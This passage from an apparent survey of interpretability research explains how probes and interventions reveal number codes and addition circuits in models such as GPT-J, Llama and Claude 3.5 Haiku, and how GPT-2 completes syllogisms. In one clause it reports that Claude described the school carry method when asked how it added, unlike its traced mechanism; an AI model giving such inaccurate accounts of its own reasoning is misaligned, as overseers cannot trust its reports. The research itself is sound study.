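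They also tried probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases. Accuracy was typically no more than 20%, although it was higher in base 5. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so a slight imprecision is enough to confuse them. The failures in bases 9 and 11 are therefore better evidence for a decimal code, since digits in those bases are about as far apart as in base 10.

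### Waves in the embeddings

Both of those studies probed states inside the model. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, probed the embeddings, before any layer has processed them. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, which all have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so a probe trained without it can identify it only from a pattern that runs through the other numbers' embeddings.

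Kadlčík and colleagues' most successful probe compresses the embedding to 100 entries and compares the result with a fixed table of sine and cosine waves. This gives each of the 1,000 candidates a score, and the probe picks the highest, much as in the last step of the clock algorithm. The probe was nearly always right in most of the models, and it consistently did better than linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. Kadlčík and colleagues say that this contradicts the linear account. It does show that waves represent the exact value much better than a single scale can, but the embedding could also contain a rough magnitude.

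OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little regularity and the wave probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of its additions wrong. It may encode numbers differently, or it may form precise representations of them in later layers.

A follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, applied wave probes to every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and lowest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did not work on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues and Levy and Geva trained their probes on question templates and bare numbers, so those probes might not work on ordinary text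 either.

The choice of probe also affected what Štefánik and colleagues could find in longer numbers, which these models split into several tokens. A general-purpose decoding tool recovered earlier parts of a number from its last token with only about 50% accuracy, while a wave probe recovered the part immediately before the last token with 99% accuracy.

### Several codes in one vector

A simplified vector with four entries shows how these codes can be combined. One entry is the number's base-2 logarithm, two give the last digit's position on a circle of ten digits, and one is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

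| Number | Magnitude | Circle (cosine) | Circle (sine) | Even or odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5.39 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 52 | 5.70 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 53 | 5.73 | −0.31 | 0.95 | −1 |

The magnitudes of 52 and 53 are almost the same, but the circle and the last entry separate them easily. 42 and 52 have the same position on the circle and the same last entry, but their magnitudes differ clearly. If a probe can read the magnitude of 52 only to within 5%, the candidates are 50 to 54, and the last digit, read from the circle, identifies 52. If noise moves the angle from 72° to 54°, halfway between the positions for 1 and 2, the circle can't separate 51 from 52, but the last entry rules out 51.

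A magnitude probe, a circular probe and a probe for even numbers would all succeed on this vector, and their results would be compatible. In a real model, each code is spread over many of the vector's entries, but a linear probe can undo this mixing. Some of the information may also be redundant. If the vector had a second circle for the tens digit, like the one Levy and Geva found, the two circles would be enough to identify 52 without the magnitude.

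A strong wave in the embeddings isn't always enough to read a number's remainder. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many kinds of models, but a linear classifier could recover the corresponding remainders from only some of them. The section on comparisons across architectures explains why.

### When the probe does better than the model

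Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where one number is in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

Yuchi and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. In Mistral 7B, the probe on the best layer had a median error of about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A probe trained on both ordinary and scientific notation could handle both. Probes trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, explaining 56% of the variation when trained on ordinary notation and tested on scientific, and 34% when trained on scientific and tested on ordinary. The model may therefore lack a single magnitude scale shared by all notations,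 even though one direction can work for both of these.

They then trained linear classifiers on 8,000 questions to predict which number was larger from a model's internal state at the end of the question. The models also answered in words, first after seeing one example and again after fine-tuning (further training) on the same 8,000 questions. One version of the fine-tuning also rewarded internal states from which the classifier could read the comparison. The table gives accuracy on new questions, in percent.

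| Model | Model's own answer | Probe | Own answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
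| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Llama 2's answers did not depend on the numbers but matched whichever position, first or second, had been correct in the example. More examples improved every model's accuracy, though the gains were small by the fifth. GPT-4.1, a larger model that answers without written reasoning, scored 94.2%, but Yuchi and colleagues could not probe it because they had no access to its internal states.

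On average, the probes were 39 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, but they had the advantage of training on 8,000 labelled questions. When the models were fine-tuned on the same questions, the gap shrank to about 5 points. The original models may well have had the necessary information but no reliable way to use it in their answers, and fine-tuning may have taught them to use it. It may also have taught them part of how to compare numbers.

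The classifier may also have done some of the comparing. If the state at the end of the question contains both magnitudes, the classifier can subtract one from the other with a weighted sum, as the probe in the earlier example did to recover a missing operand. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than a regression that estimated the ratio of the two numbers from the same state. They infer that these models probably make the comparison internally. But the classifier may have done better on close pairs because it was trained only to tell which number is larger, while the regression had to fit ratios of every size.

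Across the seven models, probes on the first three layers did better in those that gave better answers. Adding the probe to the fine-tuning also improved six of the seven. This supports a link between representation and performance, though Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never altered the representation while a model was answering, so they did not test how the model uses it. For anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning, Llama 2 is a warning: a probe score of 98% says very little about whether to trust its answers. (The section on checking a single answer covers probes that detect errors.)

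### Whether the probe learned the task itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself, rather than from information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

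A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising random labels, which is a good argument for simple probes. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 neurons improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, a popular way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

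Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on random labels, but other tests in the same work suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so one control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main results did better than this control.

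With numbers, researchers can prevent memorisation more directly by testing the probe on values left out of its training. Kadlčík and colleagues did this and confirmed that their probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Such precautions matter because even a perfect fit can be uninformative. In Cacioli's data, a regression on 4,096 entries fitted the 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layers represented magnitude best.

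### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A selective probe can still find information that has no effect on the answer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with.

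Zhu and colleagues found a similar case in Mistral, which reads 5678 one digit at a time. Its state at the 7 contains the value so far, 567. They replaced that state with the one from the same place in 9999, where the value so far is 999. When asked to add 1234, the model answered 6932, the correct sum for 5698, so only the single digit had an effect. If the model had used the value so far, it should have treated the operand as 9998. The operands' values were also readable at later words in the question, but replacing the states there changed almost nothing, except at the final token.

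Researchers sometimes conflate whether a probe can read information from a model's representations with whether the model uses that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) draws this distinction, but then says that successful probes would indicate that the model uses the information to predict the next number in a sequence.

Interventions are the most direct reply to this objection. Zhu and colleagues pushed the model's state towards larger numbers along the direction their probe had found for the result. The model then gave a larger answer up to 73% of the time, but this is a lenient test because any larger number counted as a success. Levy and Geva tested a more specific prediction, that moving a digit to the opposite point on its circle should add 5 to it modulo 10. Moving the tens digit of 375 in this way should give 325.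 When they asked Llama 3 8B to add 0 to the altered number, it gave exactly the predicted answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. An intervention along a linear magnitude direction hit its target less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but the low rate of exact hits means that the model may also hold other copies of the number.

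Kadlčík and colleagues used their probe to repair embeddings in Llama 3 1B. The probe misread the tokens for 0, 4, 977 and 999, so they adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern. The error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing internal states towards the pattern for the right answer. Their method needs the right answer in advance, so the result is stronger evidence that the pattern can influence the output than evidence of how the model normally calculates.

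The layer where a probe finds the clearest pattern may not be the layer where the model uses it. Cacioli shifted internal states along the magnitude direction while models compared quantities. These shifts had 4.1 times the effect of shifts in random directions in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where it was strongest.

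## Interventions: how language models add

The codes that probes find don't show how a model gets from 36 and 59 to 95, so researchers intervene on the model's internal state while it adds. Some describe the process in terms of waves, others in terms of a helix or single neurons, and it isn't clear at first whether they are describing the same process.

### Size and remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." It got 99.74% of new questions right, with operands up to 260. They then converted the output of each attention and feed-forward part into scores for the possible answers. Some parts raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave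 the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The feed-forward part of layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention part of layer 40 produced scores that rose and fell in waves with periods 5 and 10.

Long waves give the answer's size and short waves give its remainder. Together they identify one number, as the magnitude and the digit circle did for 52 in the previous section. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final scores add up to a peak at 108. The model also seems to approximate the answer before refining it. Between layers 20 and 30, its leading answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

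To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of its internal states. Accuracy didn't drop when they removed the long waves from the attention outputs, or the short waves (periods up to about 10) from the feed-forward outputs. They concluded that attention mainly computes the answer's remainder and the feed-forward layers mainly its size.

The short waves seem to come from the number embeddings that models learn from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to add. Trained on addition alone from random weights, the same network developed no short waves and was less accurate. When it instead started with embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on new questions.

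### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without fine-tuning them. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and accuracy was 80.5% for GPT-J (6 billion weights), 77.2% for Pythia 6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the internal state for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

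where C is a matrix that they fit by regression. A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a straight line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. To add 59 to 36, the model would turn each circle by the angle for 59 and move 59 steps along the line:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
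|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95, not 195 |

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix for the right first operand into a run with a wrong one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the full original state, or a version compressed to the nine directions along which the states vary most. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

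| Task | Full state | Compressed state | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, nine helix terms restored most of the effect of a state with 4,096 entries. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the result doesn't just reflect a formula flexible enough to fit anything. On division, multiplication and the equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose compression, which suggests that the states contain other information the model uses for these tasks.

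Within GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark trace addition through three stages:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. Later feed-forward parts, in layers 19 to 27, read this helix and raise the score of the answer.

Patching supports the outline. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 feed-forward layers accounted for 95% of the layers' total effect. The model still got 80% of the test sums right when all but about 1% of the neurons were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with values computed from the helix formula preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

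The evidence is weakest for stage 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure a form of the clock algorithm and suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They also note that the pizza algorithm exists, so finding a helix for a + b at the last token doesn't establish how the model computed it. This helix affected the answer less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. They suggest that Llama's different feed-forward design lets it use other methods as well.

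A model could in principle add using the line alone, but it probably uses circles as well because positions on the line are noisy. GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 fit a straight line very closely (R² = 0.997), yet for sums below 100, adding positions along that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time.

The helix also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A failure to carry would be the obvious explanation for answers that are 10 too low, but these errors were no more common, relative to other errors, when the sum required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead blame the last stage. The final scores have a strong wave of period 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. (The section on checking a single answer covers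 the geometry of carry errors.)

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described similar models differently. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. By patching in states from unrelated problems, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward parts. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward parts from layer 16 onwards produce the answer, and only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are needed.

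Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 responds whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose, for illustration, that three other neurons raise the scores of even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers between 140 and 165. 158 is the only number whose score all four neurons raise, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised sums.

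The researchers classified each neuron by comparing the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a given rule. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they assigned the neuron that rule. This method labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers had chosen the possible rules after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

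Their ablations show that a neuron's label helps predict which problems the neuron affects. Switching off all neurons with a given heuristic reduced accuracy on matching problems by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and usually reduced it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because each answer depends on several heuristics. Switching off neurons whose heuristics matched a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other heuristics. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier points in its training.

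The whole circuit reached a "faithfulness" of 0.96. To measure this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, then divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. They rescaled this ratio so that the full model gets 1 and a model with everything averaged gets 0. A circuit could therefore get 0.96 on a problem even if a wrong answer scored slightly higher than the right one. They also used only problems that the full model had answered correctly.

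The account is much less successful at predicting which problems a model gets wrong. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems with incorrect answers had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, and those neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They reported the work in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and described the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts with 30 million "features", artificial neurons that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others. Because the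 graph describes the substitute, it is a hypothesis about Claude until an intervention on Claude itself confirms it.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature for an operand ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

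Neither path contains an explicit carry. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away, so a rough size is enough to settle the tens digit. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it had been 89, the nearest candidate would have been 85, an error of exactly 10, like most of GPT-J's mistakes. (Claude described the school method with a carry when asked how it got the answer, which the section on checking a single answer takes up.)

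The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it in text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of academic references, just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit, because the new digit could be predicted from the table entry for 9 + 9. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

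Lindsey and colleagues don't report what share of two-digit sums the two paths would explain, so it is unclear how often Claude adds in this way. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the cases they present are the successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, and likewise the days of the week. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around the circle as a small network trained on addition modulo 12 might.

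Distributed alignment search located where the model combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either one between questions changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer worked almost every time. Yet probes didn't reliably find a circle of months for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The answer was therefore available to the rest of the model several layers before it took a circular form.

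The decisive experiments copied the contents of the answer's subspace from one kind of question into another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February" if it works with the ordinary sum, 14, at this point. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention, and for months, weekdays and hours it worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were 100 too high, the prediction held in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

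The model gets some questions wrong when the number of months is large, such as "twenty months after October". Copying the state from these incorrectly answered questions into a sum still produced the right total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy was 86%, and most of the loss was on sums of two large numbers. The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more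 probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

The neurons also partly explain how the model builds the sum. In Llama, each neuron's output is the product of two readings of the internal state. In one neuron with period 5, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds to six hours after 15:00, where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Each neuron in the group contributes an arrow on the circle of period 5, with a length that depends on how strongly the neuron responds, and the arrows add up to one that points at the right remainder. On months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the two operands between their readings in this way. On ordinary sums, both readings depend on both operands, so the computation is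 harder to interpret.

These results come from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how it converts 14 to February. To steer answers along the circles, they also needed an intervention about ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that the circles alone don't fully control what happens later in the model.

### One mechanism at several levels

These accounts are largely compatible, because a single neuron that reads a circular code can fit both. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(s − 5)/10) for a sum s. The result is 1 if s ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. If the neuron then subtracts 0.9 and outputs zero for anything negative, it responds only to sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for a last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with period 10.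 A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 can read the circle with period 100 in the same way, using the line to exclude results from 50 to 80.

The circular codes describe the form that numbers take in the model, while the heuristics describe how individual neurons respond to those numbers. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that fit both descriptions. Claude's two paths also correspond to the waves that Zhou and colleagues describe. The feature for sums near 92 plays the same role as the long waves, and the feature for sums that end in 5 plays the same role as the short ones.

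Researchers still disagree about which parts of a model compute remainders. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention mostly moves the operands and that the feed-forward parts do the adding, remainders included. The parity neurons in Llama support the second view, at least for Llama. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on a narrow task, so both groups may be right about their own models.

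Researchers also disagree about whether the models follow an algorithm. The experiments with months indicate that Llama 3.1 8B computes an intermediate sum that later layers can use in different ways, since a sum copied from "6 + 8 =" becomes "February" in one context and "14" in another. This makes it unlikely that each heuristic neuron simply promotes answers on the basis of the operands, which would leave no sum for later layers to use. Having an intermediate result is a large part of what people mean by a procedure. But "clock" is probably too generous a name for this one, because a neuron that detects a multiple of 5 together with a remainder of 1 is closer to an entry in an addition table, like Claude's feature for 6 and 9, than to a trigonometric identity.

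My reading would be that the models store numbers in a regular code and combine them with many small, partly redundant rules.

### Symbols, words and code

A model's accuracy on a calculation depends on whether it is written as an equation, a word problem or a line of code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report that Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in word problems. They asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or uses the same neurons less successfully in some formats.

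Researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama 3 models by their effect on the answer, separately for each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. When they replaced the activations of these shared neurons with their averages, the right answer quickly lost its lead. For addition and subtraction, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the right answer's score. These tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the results apply only to the last stage of the computation.

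Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the activity of its neurons.

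The repair is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. The successful run had the same operands and the same right answer, and the copied neurons are in layers where the answer is already forming, so copying them may just transfer the answer. In that case, the repair would show that the model uses the same neurons to deliver answers in both formats, but not that it computes them in the same way. A swap between problems with different operands, like Feucht and colleagues' swap from sums to months, is a harder test because it can produce an answer that the original prompt would never give.

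The neurons' labels also changed more than "form-invariant" implies. In Llama 3 8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristics in all three formats. The share ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Partial overlap was much higher, averaging 0.75 between two formats (where 1 means identical sets), and was well above chance.

Plain sums, word problems and code seem to differ more in how the operands reach the last token. As Naganna and colleagues summarise it, *All for One* (2025) found a small set of attention connections that carries the operands of a plain sum to the last token, where the model computes the answer. The same connections weren't enough for word problems and code, where the model probably needs other parts to work out what to add.

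Expressions with several operations pose a similar problem, because the model must use an intermediate result without giving it as the answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead the model to use the 9 in the multiplication and answer 27. The order of operations thus depends partly on features that are separate from the addition. This is one prompt with explicit brackets, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle 4 + 5 * 3, where the order depends on the convention that multiplication comes first.

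### Longer numbers

Whether these circuits meet the standard of procedure depends on how well their parts would extend to longer numbers. The part that computes the last digit would extend easily, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 however long the numbers are. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 are equally general.

The estimate of size extends less well to large sums. To determine the remaining digits, it must be within 5 of the true sum. That is about 5% of a sum of 95 but only 0.005% of a sum of 95,000, and the probes for magnitude in the previous section usually missed by more than 1%. Circles with longer periods would allow larger errors, up to almost 50 with a reliable circle of period 100 and almost 500 with one of period 1,000. A model with a circle for every decimal place could in principle add numbers of any length, but it would need a way to keep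 the circles consistent when one column carries into the next.

Some parts of the mechanism clearly work only within a range of numbers. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a sum of 15,000. Even the helix has a break at 100 in GPT-J, where the main direction of variation jumps, so Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their analysis to operands with one or two digits. Nikankin and colleagues' experiments on Llama stop at 1,000, the limit for single-token numbers.

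Beyond that limit, the model also has to carry between tokens, which none of these interventions tested. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warn that models that read one digit at a time may need other methods. In Gemma4-12B, periodic directions have only a weak effect on the answer (see the section on comparisons across architectures). The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, which has a separate stream for each digit, is closer to the column method people use.

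The circuits are also too unreliable within their range to count as a valid procedure. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and the mechanism does not prevent its size estimate from falling nearer to the wrong ten. A model can add more reliably if it writes out its work. Column addition requires only the 100 sums of two single digits plus a carry, and a network can memorise a complete table of those sums. If the model applies the table one column at a time and writes down each carry, it no longer needs the rough estimate of size.

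## Probes and interventions on logical inference

Deduction, like column addition, needs only a small set of rules, which apply to arguments about any subject. For example, "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C" is valid whatever A, B and C stand for.

To represent such rules, a network has to represent negation, connectives and quantifiers as well as store facts. Negation reverses a statement's truth value. Connectives determine the truth value of combined statements, so when only one of two statements is true, joining them with "or" gives a true statement and joining them with "and" gives a false one. Quantifiers matter because "all" and "some" support different conclusions. The network also needs an inference step that depends only on an argument's form, so that replacing the terms never changes whether the conclusion follows.

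### One syllogism in GPT-2

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit that completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights. They used random letters as the terms and counted an answer as correct if the model scored C higher than B, the shared or "middle" term. GPT-2 Medium got 67% right, compared with 50% for guessing between the two letters.

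To locate the inference, they replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", so that C no longer followed. They then patched in states from the intact prompt. In a separate test, they replaced all the letters to see which attention heads carry them to the end of the prompt. According to their account, the model completes the syllogism in four steps:

1. Some heads find that B came after "A are" in the first premise, so they push the answer towards B.
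2. At the second B, heads in layers 5 to 7 register that B has occurred before.
3. At C, a head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score. Its weights do the same for any letter it attends to.
4. Heads in layers 14 to 18 copy the state at C to the last token, and C overtakes B.

Replacing these heads' outputs with averages reduced the model's preference for C. Keeping only these heads and averaging all the others restored it completely. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "Each … is" replaced "All … are".

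The mechanism doesn't depend on which letters are used, but it may not be a rule about "all". Kim and colleagues describe it as error correction and note that human experts reason differently. The model starts to repeat the first premise, then suppresses the repeated term. In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", the letters are in the same places as in the valid argument, so suppressing B would again give C, which doesn't follow. Tests on valid arguments alone can't rule out this error.

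Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without extra assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. On the others, accuracy fell as low as 4%. The model scored 8% on "No C are B. All A are B. Therefore, no A are C", and in the other 92% of cases it favoured "no A are B", which contradicts a premise. Accuracy was at most 24% on all four forms in which the middle term comes last in both premises, so accuracy depends heavily on how the words are arranged, even when the argument is valid.

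Models with similar circuits can differ widely in accuracy. Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns of activity in Pythia 410M, which got 99% of the letter syllogisms right, and in Pythia 1B, which got 30%.

### Where beliefs enter

When words replace the letters, the premises can be true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") or false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"), but the form is valid either way. Removing the circuit hurt performance on both kinds of premises. Keeping only the circuit largely restored performance on true premises but failed to restore it on false ones, so the model must also rely on other heads when the premises are false.

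Kim and colleagues then changed only the subject of the syllogism, such as "pilots", which shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond". With letters, the change made no difference on average. With words, it reduced the right answer's lead by 0.66 points of score, although the effect varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.27). They conclude that heads carrying world knowledge contaminate the formal mechanism. (Later sections compare belief bias in people and models, and describe a symbolic formula for the states of another model, GPT-OSS, on syllogisms.)

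### A proof with two rules

*A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) studies problems in which the model must first work out which rule to use. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The model is told that A and D are true and B is false, and it has to work out whether C is true.

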